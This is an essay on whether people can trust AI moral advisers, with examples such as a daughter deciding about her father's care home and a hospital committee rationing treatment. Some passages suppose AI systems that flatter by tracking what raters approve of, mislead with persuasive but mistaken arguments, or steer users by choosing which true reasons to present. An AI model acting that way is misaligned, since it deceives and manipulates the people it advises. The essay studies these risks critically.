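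The second adviser is plausible, because developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like. Human advisers can have the same problem. A priest who has absorbed the opinions of his parish could agree with the daughter on 100 settled cases without any special insight into the next one. She has less need of his record if he can give her reasons that she can weigh, but when nobody can understand an adviser's reasons, the record is the only basis for trusting the advice.

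### Ways of telling the advisers apart

Researchers could test a system on questions where moral opinion has changed. For example, they might train it only on texts written before 1750 and ask it about slavery. A system that tracked what people approved of at the time would probably accept slavery, so one that condemned it would deserve more trust as a guide to what is right. However, it might have picked up that answer from early opponents of slavery.

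The test still treats present-day opinion as the correct answer, so an adviser that predicted what people would later approve of would also pass. Some philosophers would accept this, because they think what is right is whatever people would agree on after enough reflection. But people may come to agree because of fashion or pressure instead, or even because of the adviser, since conversations with chatbots can change people's moral views. If a hundred million people consulted one system about eating meat and later came to agree with it, their agreement would be poor evidence that it had been right. The daughter also can't wait to see what people later approve of, because she has only until the end of the month.

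A quicker test is to change only what people approve of. A researcher could describe a cruel custom, then add that everyone in the town accepts it. An adviser that tracks local opinion would then judge the custom less harshly. The test would miss an adviser that had instead learned the opinions of the people who rated its answers in training, because a sentence about a town wouldn't change those opinions.

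Much moral advice rests on factual claims, which are easier to check. If an adviser says the father would settle in the home within a few weeks, the daughter can ask staff there how long other residents took. If the adviser often gets such facts wrong, that is a good reason to doubt its verdicts too. Getting them right helps but isn't enough, because two advisers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether safety matters more than living where one chooses.

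For cases where experts disagree, Ross proposes building several opaque systems with different designs and training data, and checking whether they reach the same decision. If five advisers are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time.

Almost all of this benefit disappears if the advisers share their errors. Five systems that learned from much the same writing, and from raters with much the same opinions, could all be approval trackers and agree for that reason. Ross says it is unclear whether enough sufficiently different systems exist. Disagreement is useful in a different way, because if two advisers give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong.

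These tests can give moderate confidence in an adviser, especially on questions close to ones people already understand. They don't provide the kind of evidence people have for paracetamol. An AI adviser might well be reliable on contested moral questions, but nobody currently has a good way to show it, so the third premise of the argument from reliability is unproven for those questions.

### Does moral advice need someone who has lived?

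Some objections would remain even if an adviser were perfectly reliable. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue treatment, he will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give, follows it, and sleeps well that night.

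Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish. He sees nothing foolish in using an app to work out mortgage payments, or in letting a good mechanic decide how to fix a car, because it doesn't matter who does the thinking in those cases. But Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, holds that a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later thinks the decision was wrong, his remorse will be about what he did, and he can't pass it on to the app.

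Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets its force partly from the life of the person who gives it. A remark can be profound when it comes from someone who has faced the same choice, but banal when it is printed on a tea towel. A person who gives advice speaks seriously, knowing that others may hold her responsible for her words. A machine hasn't lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and it can't feel remorse. Sparrow concludes that a machine could give only the kind of help a book gives, such as a new way of looking at the problem.

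The objection explains why the daughter might value her friend's advice more than a chatbot's, even if both used the same words. The friend knows what it was like to drive home after leaving her mother in a care home. That experience gives her advice weight, but it can also mislead her. If she still feels guilty, she may advise against a move that would be good for the father.

A simpler fault in Adam's behaviour is that he hardly thinks. If he had asked the doctors what his father's life would be like, considered what his father would have wanted, and then consulted the app because he still couldn't decide, he would look much less foolish, even though he would be consulting the same machine. Sreenivasan makes this point about people who ask instead of thinking.

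Sparrow would reject the assumption that the app is perfectly reliable, because he believes the reliability of moral advice can't be calculated. But he also says that people can't make a moral decision right just by approving of it. If Adam can be wrong, one adviser can be wrong more often than another, even if nobody can count the errors. Someone whose father's life depended on the answer would have reason to prefer the adviser that was wrong less often, whether or not it had lived a life.

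One part of the objection still holds despite these replies. Adam is responsible for what he does, and the app can't share that responsibility as a priest could. The company that sells a chatbot can pay compensation or correct a fault, but no one there considered this particular case. This doesn't make it wrong for Adam to take the app's advice, but he can't use the advice as an excuse.

### Does caring for someone require one's own judgement?

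Another objection concerns the person who is owed care. The father wants his daughter to make the correct decision and to make it by thinking about him. He might feel let down if he learned that she had typed his circumstances into a chatbot and done what it recommended. On this view, some duties require a particular person's judgement, so even a perfect adviser couldn't carry them out for her.

The law doesn't let people delegate some responsibilities. In England and Wales, the Trustee Act 2000 allows the trustees of a private trust to let an agent manage its investments, but not decide who should receive its assets. Someone who becomes a trustee agrees to make that decision personally, however competent the agent is.

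A defender of AI advice can reply that care also requires making the right decision. The duty exists for the father's benefit, and he would gain little from his daughter's sincere reflection if it led her to leave him somewhere dangerous. Parents often show care for their children by admitting that a doctor knows better. If the daughter ignored an adviser she knew was more reliable than she was in order to prove her devotion, she would be putting her own role ahead of her father's welfare.

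Both sides are partly right, because care involves more than deciding what to do. The daughter has to notice that her father has stopped cooking, ask what frightens him about the home, and change her mind if he changes his. An adviser can't do these things for her, and its advice will be poor if she doesn't do them. Once she has, accepting help with the final choice takes little away from her care for him. The objection is stronger against someone who follows advice to avoid paying attention. The father also has a say under this objection, since he can tell her whether he minds her taking advice.

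### An adviser better than any human

The hardest case is an AI system that reasons about ethics better than any person. Such a system might notice considerations everyone has missed, and anyone who ignored its advice could do avoidable harm. If it could explain its conclusions, the difficulty would mostly disappear. People often recognise a good argument they couldn't have invented, just as most people who understand a proof couldn't have found it themselves.

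Some arguments might be too long for anyone to follow, a problem mathematicians have already met. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could work through by hand. Mathematicians can accept such proofs because each step follows fixed rules, so other programs can check it.

A moral argument has few steps of this kind. A person has to judge whether a promise is like an earlier one, or whether a small benefit to many people outweighs a large loss to one. Many people could divide the steps between them, but small doubts about each step add up. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

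In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, describes philosophy as a debate with no natural end, since a new counterargument may always turn up. People can often check a mathematical answer even when they couldn't find it themselves, but they have no similar way to confirm a philosophical one. Dai has worried that AI systems could become very capable in other fields before they are good at philosophy, and that they could mislead people with persuasive but mistaken arguments. People might then struggle to tell whether an AI is better than they are at moral reasoning or only more persuasive.

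People may already be accepting superhuman guidance when they follow a chess engine. A grandmaster will trust an engine's move without seeing its purpose, because engines beat the best human players. For some endgames, computers have worked out every position backwards from checkmate. The resulting tables include forced wins more than 500 moves long, in which almost any move other than the listed one would give up the win. Nobody doubts these moves, although grandmasters can't explain many of them.

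The comparison holds for opacity, but chess advice is easier to verify because the rules define checkmate and even a beginner can recognise it. A moral adviser has no equivalent endpoint to work back from or play towards. If the daughter follows the chatbot's advice and her father is content a year later, that is encouraging, but the advice might still have been wrong, for instance because it sacrificed her health for a small gain to him. Chess also leaves the choice of goal to the player, so an engine that can show a grandfather how to beat his granddaughter can't show him whether he should let her win.

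A superhuman adviser would be most valuable when it disagreed with people, but that is also when they would find it hardest to trust. Suppose an adviser answers 1,000 moral questions and gets 99% of them right. Only two of the questions have shocking correct answers, and the adviser gets both right. It makes ten mistakes on the others, and half of those mistakes are shocking verdicts. Only two of its seven shocking verdicts are therefore correct. Even with an adviser this reliable, people should think that a shocking verdict is probably wrong.

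These numbers are invented, and shocking moral truths may be more common than the example assumes. Slaveholders, for instance, found the case for abolition shocking. It would therefore be sensible to investigate a shocking verdict before deciding whether to act on it. People could ask for the strongest arguments, put the question to other advisers, and look for factual mistakes. Two of the seven verdicts in the example are true, so a society that ignored all seven would miss two truths it could have learned from a wiser adviser.

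### When to rely on advice nobody can explain

How much evidence of reliability people need depends on what happens if the advice is wrong. Ross suggests asking whether the decision has ethically significant consequences, whether a transparent process would work equally well, and whether the benefits of success outweigh the harms of failing and of not attempting the task. For moral advice, it also matters whether anyone could undo a mistake, and whether the person harmed is the one who chose to trust the adviser. The table applies these tests to verdicts for which nobody has found a convincing argument.

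| Decision | Can someone undo a mistake? | Who bears most of the cost? | Reasonable use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to an off-colour joke | Usually, with an apology | The person who asked | Follow it |
| Giving a kidney to a stranger | No | The person who asked | Treat it as a reason to think again |
| Trying the care home for two weeks | Mostly | The father | Suggest it to him and let him decide |
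| Selling the father's house | Rarely | The father | Don't sell on this basis |
| Choosing two of five patients | No | The patients | Don't choose on this basis |

People may take risks with their own lives that they may not take with other people's. A man who gives away a kidney because of an unexplained verdict is unwise, but if he has wronged anyone, it is mainly himself. The father, however, hasn't agreed to risk his house on a chatbot's reliability, and the patients never chose the system. Apart from the question of what decision-makers owe the people affected, a decision needs stronger evidence when others bear the risk.

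The factors can conflict. High stakes increase both the benefit of a good adviser and the harm of a bad one. Enoch's argument about risk still applies, so if the daughter had strong evidence that an adviser judged such cases better than she did, the danger to her father would be a reason to listen to it. But nobody can yet provide that evidence for contested questions, so high stakes are mostly a reason for caution.

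Refusing advice also has drawbacks when a decision can't wait. Suppose the hospital committee has an hour to choose two patients, its members are evenly split, and none can explain the AI system's ranking. Doing nothing would waste the treatment, but the committee could draw lots. Babic and colleagues think a random process could be justifiable for distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency, though they consider it wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances. By drawing lots, the committee would give up any insight the ranking offered into the patients' claims, but it would give each patient the same chance, for a reason all five could understand.

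## Does it help if the AI offers reasons and leaves the verdict to the user?

Nobody yet has a good way to show that an AI adviser's verdicts on contested moral questions are reliable. Some philosophers therefore want advisers to offer reasons and leave the verdict to the user. The daughter could then judge each reason for herself. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether the adviser is trustworthy or whether anyone can understand how it works, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

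Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from someone, deference and inspiration. In their example, two friends, Sonja and Rahij, are thinking of going for a walk. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, which is deference. If he points at the window, she can look for herself, which is inspiration. Inspiration can work even when the speaker is insincere. In another example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake.

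Even a coin toss can help in this way. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result reflected what they already wanted. If the daughter tossed a coin and it came up for the care home, she might notice that she was disappointed.

But the proposal removes the need for trust only where users can check things for themselves. If the chatbot says that most new residents settle within a month, the daughter has to look for evidence or take its word.

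Users also need some reason to pay attention. Landes and colleagues imagine that Sonja laughs off Rahij's usual joke, but checks her work when Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks whether she ran the right tests. Nobody can follow up every remark, so an adviser's competence still matters when people decide which suggestions to consider.

### Designs for an adviser

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described one design in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). Users choose the values the system should apply, and it tells them what those values imply in a particular case. Moral experts set limits in advance so that it can't recommend anything plainly immoral. If the daughter had ranked respect for her father's wishes above his safety, it might reply that by her own principles he should stay at home. A similar design by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen would also monitor factors such as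 stress and lack of sleep. It might tell her that she has slept badly all week and should decide tomorrow.

This adviser still gives a verdict, although the user can reject it. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that users can follow its recommendation without understanding how their values led to it. If the daughter disagrees with the recommendation, she can only obey or refuse. Landes and colleagues add that the system never challenges the values she gave it, so it helps only people whose values are already good. She might also feel that she had already done her moral thinking when she filled in the settings.

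In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers proposed an alternative, an assistant that supplies facts, asks what the user means, and points out contradictions and signs of bias. It has no set of values to apply and doesn't rule on the question, but once the user has decided, it can suggest how to carry that out. If the daughter writes "He can't stay there, it isn't safe," it might ask what she means by safe, and whether she knows how often residents fall in care homes. If she also says that competent adults may take risks with their own lives, it might ask why her father may not.

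Landes and colleagues prefer this design because it makes the AI an "inspiration machine", which helps users make up their own minds, rather than an "authority machine", which issues advice for them to follow. The difference depends on more than whether the AI asks questions or makes statements. The daughter may hear the question "Are you sure you want to put him in a home?" as a verdict. The blunt statement "Moving him is right because it would make your life easier" might show her a motive she hadn't admitted, and lead her to reject it. Designers can't fully control which kind of machine they have built, because one user may treat a sentence as a prompt to think while another treats it as an instruction.

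Cheng and colleagues propose the roles of deliberator and strategist as alternatives to the oracle, and an ordinary chatbot could fill either one. As a deliberator, it could set out the reasons for and against moving the father. As a strategist, it could explain what would probably follow from a morning carer, a gas alarm or a two-week trial at the home.

Developers can also make models less likely to decide for users. Cheng and colleagues found that models gave fewer direct judgements and decisions when the prompt said that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone. Without being told this, the models often assumed that the user had a different goal. When asked to pick the user's goal from three options, three commercial models chose a fast answer 49–58% of the time, compared with 0–8% for four small open models.

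Users don't always prefer an AI that leaves the verdict to them. Two hundred people compared ordinary direct answers with answers from models that researchers had retrained to leave more of the judgement to the user. They preferred the direct answers at first sight, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. This shows which answers people expected to help them, but not whether those answers did help. It also suggests that a company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate reactions will tend to produce one that gives verdicts.

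### Who chooses the reasons?

An adviser that never gives a verdict can still steer the user towards one. Suppose there are ten about equally strong considerations in the father's case, five on each side. The chatbot mentions four that favour the care home and one that favours staying. Everything it says is true, and the daughter gives each point the right weight. She will still conclude that he should move, although the full list is evenly balanced.

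She can't discover the problem by checking the arguments one at a time, because nothing is wrong with any of them. Whether an argument is good doesn't depend on who makes it, but a selection of good arguments can still make a bad case. She therefore has to trust the adviser to choose the arguments fairly, which is part of the trust the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

Questions also direct her attention. "What happens if he falls at night?" and "What would he miss most?" are both reasonable, but they lead her to think about different things. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if she writes that she is terrified of another fall, the reply may dwell on falls simply because she did.

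In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) consider outside influences on such systems unavoidable. Even when a system applies the user's own values, other people decide what data it learns from and how it presents its answers. If a company making those decisions sold advertising to care homes, for example, it would have a reason to prefer some considerations to others.

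The daughter can partly protect herself. She can ask for the strongest case for each option, or use the chatbot as a devil's advocate, a role that Seville and Field suggested for AI in 2000. Better still, she can show the list to her father and ask what is missing. He may say that his wife died in that house, a fact the chatbot had no access to.

### Reasons that users can't weigh

O'Neill and colleagues also warn that an AI assistant may lead users to adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. This can happen even when the assistant supplies many reasons. The brother could ask a chatbot for arguments, choose the one that sounds best and repeat it to his sister. He would then have an argument to give instead of "the priest thinks so", but he might understand little more than before. If he then applied the argument to the neighbour with dementia, he would show that he had learned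 the words without understanding why they mattered.

Time pressure makes this more likely. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish help during a decision from help beforehand, when an assistant might offer practice cases or find patterns in the user's past judgements. If the daughter had thought about similar families in the autumn, she might now weigh what the chatbot tells her better. With the care home waiting for an answer, she is more likely to accept the first argument that seems good enough.

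Arguments can also suit the user too well. O'Neill and colleagues imagine Flora, who can't decide whether to give up meat. An assistant could base its arguments on her existing values, so if she is a utilitarian, it would give her utilitarian arguments for each diet. She could assess these more easily, but they would do little to show her the considerations a critic of utilitarianism would raise.

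### Losing the skill

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that people could lose moral skills if machines leave them with too little practice. Landes and colleagues argue that if the machine stopped working, someone who had only followed its advice would be no better at moral decisions than before, and might be worse. They think the loss would matter even if she had become better at something else, because moral skill is valuable in itself and not just as a way of getting good results.

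The loss could affect other people too. Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people who leave moral judgement to an authority free-ride on those who still use their own.

Evidence from other skills is mixed. Landes and colleagues cite research linking habitual use of GPS to poorer spatial memory when people find their own way. They also mention a study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. A driver can follow GPS instructions without learning the route, while a Go player who studies a program's moves still has to play the next game alone. The comparison supports designs that leave the user with work to do, but it doesn't show that moral judgement improves in the same way, because Go players find out whether they have won and people making moral decisions may not get such clear feedback.

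A Socratic assistant could weaken a user's ability to notice moral questions while giving her practice at answering them. If it always asks the daughter what her father wants, she will practice answering that question but not remembering to ask it. Most of the time, nobody will point out that a moral question has come up. When her brother goes quiet at dinner, she has to notice for herself that something is wrong.

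### Advisers that know the user, and advisers that don't

An adviser that knows someone well can give more relevant help, but it may also tell her only what she already thinks. Giubilini, Voinea and colleagues have proposed iSAGE, a language model trained on a person's ethical views and past decisions. This "digital ethical twin" would help its user see what she values and how her values have changed. Landes and colleagues approve of iSAGE because they think it would prompt reflection.

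For the daughter, iSAGE might point out that she has put family duty first in every major decision since she was twenty. That could be useful to know, but it doesn't establish whether she should do so again. She may now think she was wrong. The system would then have to choose between the values in her history and the ones she is moving towards, and her old messages don't show which are better.

In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Muriel Leuenberger argues that deciding what to do is personal, and that this counts in favour of general advisers over personalised ones. She builds on work by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who thinks general advisers also have limits.

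Queloz (2025) starts from the idea that truths in some subjects form a system. In arithmetic, someone who knows some of the truths can work out others and use contradictions to find mistakes. Queloz argues that, to the extent moral truths don't form such a system, language models can't rely on one to get from what they have learned to the right answer. Values can conflict, and knowing that the father's freedom and his safety both matter doesn't tell anyone how to weigh them in his case. Queloz concludes that human agency has to play a greater part in such decisions.

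*On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), a short reply to Leuenberger, applies this to both general and personalised advisers. The care-home case suggests why both might struggle. Two daughters in the same position might reasonably choose differently, one giving up her job to look after her father and the other finding him a good home. A general adviser can explain what is at stake but may have no basis for telling either woman which life to choose. A personalised one can predict what each would choose, but the prediction doesn't make the decision for her.

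The argument gives the daughter a good reason to reach the verdict herself, but it doesn't make whatever she chooses right, because her father's interests don't depend on what kind of person she wants to be. The argument is also less convincing for the hospital committee, because patients' access to a treatment shouldn't depend on the personal commitments of whoever is on duty.

### Do people look at reasons?

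A design that relies on reasons will fail if people ignore them. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a thesis from Karlsruhe, reports two experiments on when people open an explanation of an AI decision. The analyses included 393 Americans in the first experiment and 492 in the second. Participants read about a self-driving car that couldn't avoid an accident. Some chose which group of pedestrians it should hit, and others chose which objects it should damage. They then saw the AI's choice and could open an explanation of how it had decided.

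Most people opened the explanation. In the first experiment, 85% of those with the pedestrian version and 88% of those with the property version did so. In the second, the figures were 86% and 85%. Neither difference was significant. The table divides participants by whether the AI made the same choice they did.

| What was at risk | AI's choice | Opened it, first experiment | Opened it, second experiment |
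|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Different | 91% | 91% |
| Objects | Same | 84% | 79% |
| Pedestrians | Different | 77% | 87% |
| Pedestrians | Same | 88% | 85% |

The experiments did not consistently show that people avoid explanations when an AI disagrees with them on a moral question. The pattern appeared in the first experiment, where the AI disagreed with only 50 participants, but not in the second, which balanced agreement and disagreement.

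People's motives predicted their behaviour better. In the second experiment, each extra point on a seven-point scale measuring how much people wanted an accurate understanding roughly tripled the odds that they opened the explanation. When the AI had disagreed, each extra point for wanting to defend their own choice cut the odds by more than half, which would lower an 85% chance of opening the explanation to about 72%. This effect looked weaker when the AI had agreed, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants were more defensive about pedestrians than about objects (4.93 against 4.50). Hüholt measured these motives rather than assigning them, so the results can't prove that defensiveness made people skip the explanation.

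The high overall rates probably overstate people's interest in reasons. Opening the explanation took no extra time, because participants had to wait a minute and a half either way. They were also judging an imaginary accident involving strangers. The daughter has less time and more to lose, and she might avoid an explanation that suggested she was being selfish. Opening an explanation also doesn't show that someone thought about it.

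Some people may not want the verdict left to them. In two other experiments in the thesis, with 5,639 participants, people could decide about a charitable donation themselves or hand the decision over. They were more willing to hand it to an AI than to another person. Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. When the donation was real, participants also rated the AI as more capable, which Hüholt interprets as a way of justifying the delegation.

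### Wanting reasons and using them

People seem to miss reasons when an AI doesn't give any. In research published in 2026, participants put moral questions to Delphi, the model behind the Ask Delphi website, through either a web page or a humanlike robot. They rated both versions as morally competent and trustworthy, but both fell short because they didn't justify their verdicts. Participants were also hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

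People can want a justification without basing their decision on it, so this need not conflict with the trolley and laptop experiments, in which adding an argument to advice did not detectably increase its influence. Similarly, participants rated Delphi highly and thought it competent, although it had given them no reasons.

Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that explanations can reassure people without helping them tell good advice from bad. Hüholt cites one study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and another in which explanations with no real information increased trust. If moral reasons have the same effect, a chatbot that gives them will seem more satisfying to users without helping them make better decisions.

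None of this refutes the Socratic proposal, because the adviser in the trolley and laptop experiments gave a verdict as well as reasons. Someone who already has an answer may have little reason to study the argument for it. People who get only questions or arguments have to think about them before they can reach a conclusion.

### How to test a Socratic adviser

The claim that needs testing is that people who use a Socratic adviser later judge better without it. Researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups and give everyone the same dilemmas over several weeks:

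- one group gets a verdict with reasons
- one gets arguments on both sides and no verdict
- one gets Socratic questions
- one thinks about each dilemma alone for the same length of time

All four groups would judge new cases without AI at the start, at the end, and again three months later, so that researchers could measure improvement.

To score the answers, researchers could adapt the dementia test for chatbots and see how people respond when details of a case change. A panel of people with different moral views would decide beforehand which changes should matter. Each participant could then get a sensitivity score:

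sensitivity: S = R − I

A participant's score is the share of relevant changes that affect their judgement (R) minus the share of irrelevant changes that do (I). Responding to 8 of 10 relevant changes and 3 of 10 irrelevant ones gives a score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. People who never change their minds score 0, and so do people who change them every time. Participants should also explain their judgements in their own words, since Hills counts this as part of moral understanding, and the raters who assess the explanations shouldn't know which group each participant was in.

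The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 251

people in each group, or about 1,000 in total, plus extra to replace those who drop out.

The group that thinks alone is essential. If the Socratic group did better than the group that received verdicts but no better than the group that thought alone, the Socratic assistant would only have done less harm than one that gives verdicts. The Socratic group would have to do better than the group that thought alone to show that people learned from the assistant's questions.

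Another test could give everyone a one-sided list of true arguments and record who asks what is missing. Researchers should also let some participants choose freely between the Socratic assistant and an ordinary chatbot. Thinking through a dilemma is tiring, and an assistant that improves people's judgement in a paid study won't help the daughter much if she gives up after three questions and asks another chatbot what to do.

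## Why should society be able to examine moral decisions?

The hospital committee will treat two of the five patients and turn three away, and the patients can't ignore its decision the way the daughter can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. Many philosophers think that people in the patients' position should be able to examine the decision. They defend this publicity requirement on four main grounds: it shows respect for the patients, keeps power under control, helps people discover mistakes, and helps them run their own lives. Some of these grounds give only the patients a claim to examine the decision, while others give everybody one.

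### Respect

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if openly stating the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. A hospital that secretly favoured its donors' relatives would fail this test, because other patients would resist once it announced the rule. Kant warned that passing the test doesn't make an action just, since a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

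John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Under his publicity condition, everyone must know the chosen principles and know that others accept them. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explained wrongness in terms of justification. Roughly, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone.

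The argument from respect has two premises: people can understand reasons and guide their lives by them, and imposing a rule on them without a justification they could assess treats them as things to manage. The committee imposes its ranking on the patients, so it owes them such a justification.

A decision can be justifiable even if nobody ever explains it. Suppose the committee ranks the patients by a principle none of them could reasonably reject, then shreds its notes. The ranking seems to wrong no one, so perhaps respect requires only that a good justification exists. But the patient in fourth place can't tell this committee from one that sold his place to somebody else. If he asks for the reasons and the committee refuses, it is asking him to accept a possible death on trust, which is hard to call respectful. This supports a duty to give the patients reasons, but it doesn't yet explain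 why anyone else should see them.

### Power

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the wider public a claim too. He defines power as one-way control, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same in return. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Using power for good ends is not normally enough. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures, and the community must have authorised them to hold it.
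2. Power meets these two conditions only if members of the community can find out that it does.
3. They can find out only if those in power can explain how they decide, including how they use any computer systems.
4. People who exercise power through systems they can't explain therefore normally lack legitimacy and authority.

The second premise is the most controversial. To support it, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter wardens at random, tells them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a woman to pick up a wrapper, but can't show that he is a warden. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority over her, even though the computer selected him. He argues similarly that rules that bind the powerful restore some equality between them and everyone else, but that people don't enjoy that equality if they can't tell whether the powerful obey the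 rules.

A sceptic could reply that the warden has authority and merely can't prove it, like a police officer who has left her badge at home. Even then, the passer-by would have good reason not to obey the warden. Most of the conclusion would also follow from the weaker premise that nobody should have to submit to power that no one can check.

The Australian government's "Robodebt" system estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their income, then sent debt notices to those who seemed to have claimed too much in benefits. Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have had earnings while she was claiming. The government had no legal basis for treating people this way. Lazar points out that people needed an explanation of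 the system's decisions to see that it was applying a rule it should not have used.

He asks that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether the system as a whole is in order, not that every decision be explained. Where publishing the details would let people cheat, elected representatives could examine them in private. A hospital can show what rule it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who authorised it to decide, without anyone knowing what the decision-makers were thinking. Human committees can therefore meet this standard even if, as the evidence on invented reasons suggests, their members are poor judges of their own motives.

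Someone might object that the hospital should use an opaque ranking if it would save ten more lives a year than any ranking the hospital could explain. Lazar answers that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator, whom people would still have reason to overthrow. He accepts medical treatments whose workings aren't understood because trials can test them and because doctors and patients usually want the same thing, but opaque systems of power often lack both safeguards. He also allows that a sufficiently important goal can outweigh legitimacy, but doesn't say how important it must be. His argument gives the hospital a serious reason not to use the opaque ranking, but it doesn't settle every case.

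### Error

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to let outsiders examine moral decisions, even those made by a committee with full authority. Everyone makes mistakes, and people rarely look hard for their own. Those who disagree with a decision have more motive to find its faults, and often know things the decision-maker doesn't. Mistakes should therefore be less likely to last when outsiders can criticise decisions. Mill thought people were entitled to act on an opinion with confidence only if others were free to try to disprove it.

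Having more people examine a decision can make a mistake much more likely to be noticed. Suppose a ranking contains a mistake that any one reader has a 10% chance of noticing. If five committee members check it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 30 independent readers, it is about 96%. But adding readers makes little difference if they all share the same prejudice.

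In the early 1960s, when dialysis was new and scarce, a committee of seven anonymous citizens in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive it. In 1962, *Life* magazine described how the committee made its choices. Its members had considered factors such as income, number of children and churchgoing. Critics later accused them of rewarding middle-class respectability, an objection no outsider could have made while the method was secret.

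But outsiders can also make a decision worse. If newspapers campaign for the most photogenic of the five patients, the committee may give in and claim it was correcting a mistake. Openness can also make members say what sounds safe. In 1993, members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found signs that this made members both more disciplined and more conformist, and the gain in discipline appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity. Mill's argument therefore supports publishing the reasons for a decision more strongly than televising every discussion that leads to one.

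### Agency

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions they didn't choose and can't easily leave, such as a benefits office. People need explanations to look after their own interests, an ability she calls informed self-advocacy. To plan, they need to know the rules in advance. To contest a decision, they need to know how the rules led to it. They can do neither when decisions are opaque. Her argument also relies on the view that institutions can provide explanations without too great a burden.

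A patient who learns only that he came fourth can do nothing with the information. If the committee tells him that he came fourth because his file shows a current infection, he can get it treated or point out that the file is someone else's. Lazar considers this argument complementary to his own. Under this argument, the person whose case is being decided has a right, whereas Lazar is mainly concerned with what the powerful owe the community.

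Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that people can follow guidance they don't understand without undermining their agency. A child can avoid burns because she knows that stoves are hot, or because she obeys her parents. If she only obeys, she does the right thing without understanding why, which Ferreira calls mere conformity. Adults do the same when they follow medical advice. Ferreira describes this as a division of deliberative labour, in which some people do the thinking and others act on the result. If people insisted on understanding everything, they would be limited to goals they could reach by their own reasoning.

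Ferreira's main example is a bank manager who uses an opaque algorithm to assess business loans. If the algorithm predicts repayment well, the manager can make good loans without knowing how it works. But Ferreira admits that merely conforming to guidance is second-best, because people who don't understand it can't safely extend it to new cases. The manager may notice that the algorithm uses customer reviews and wrongly conclude that good reviews are enough to justify a loan.

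The objection applies better to the manager than to a business owner whose application he rejects. She wants to know what to change before she applies again, and people who merely conform to guidance have difficulty extending it to a new case like this. Ferreira also assumes that the process works and has a worthwhile aim, but a person contesting a decision may dispute both. He shows that people can often use opaque guidance without losing control of their lives, but his argument gives them no way to challenge a decision that goes against them.

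### Can secrecy make an act right?

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that secrecy could sometimes be right. Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences, and publicity can change them. Suppose a doctor has promised the last dose of a drug to one patient, but could save two others by secretly dividing it between them. Dividing it saves one more life if nobody finds out, but if people do, patients may stop trusting doctors' promises, and more may die.

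In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He added that this view should also be kept fairly secret, because people who heard it would make too many exceptions in their own favour. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality. It conflicts with Kant's test, because the doctor couldn't announce her principle without destroying the trust it depends on.

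Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that if consequences determine what is right, secrecy must sometimes affect whether an act is right. This also helps them explain why people disapprove of some acts that utilitarianism recommends. For example, a strong feeling that doctors must keep their promises is useful, so it may be worth encouraging even if breaking a promise is occasionally right.

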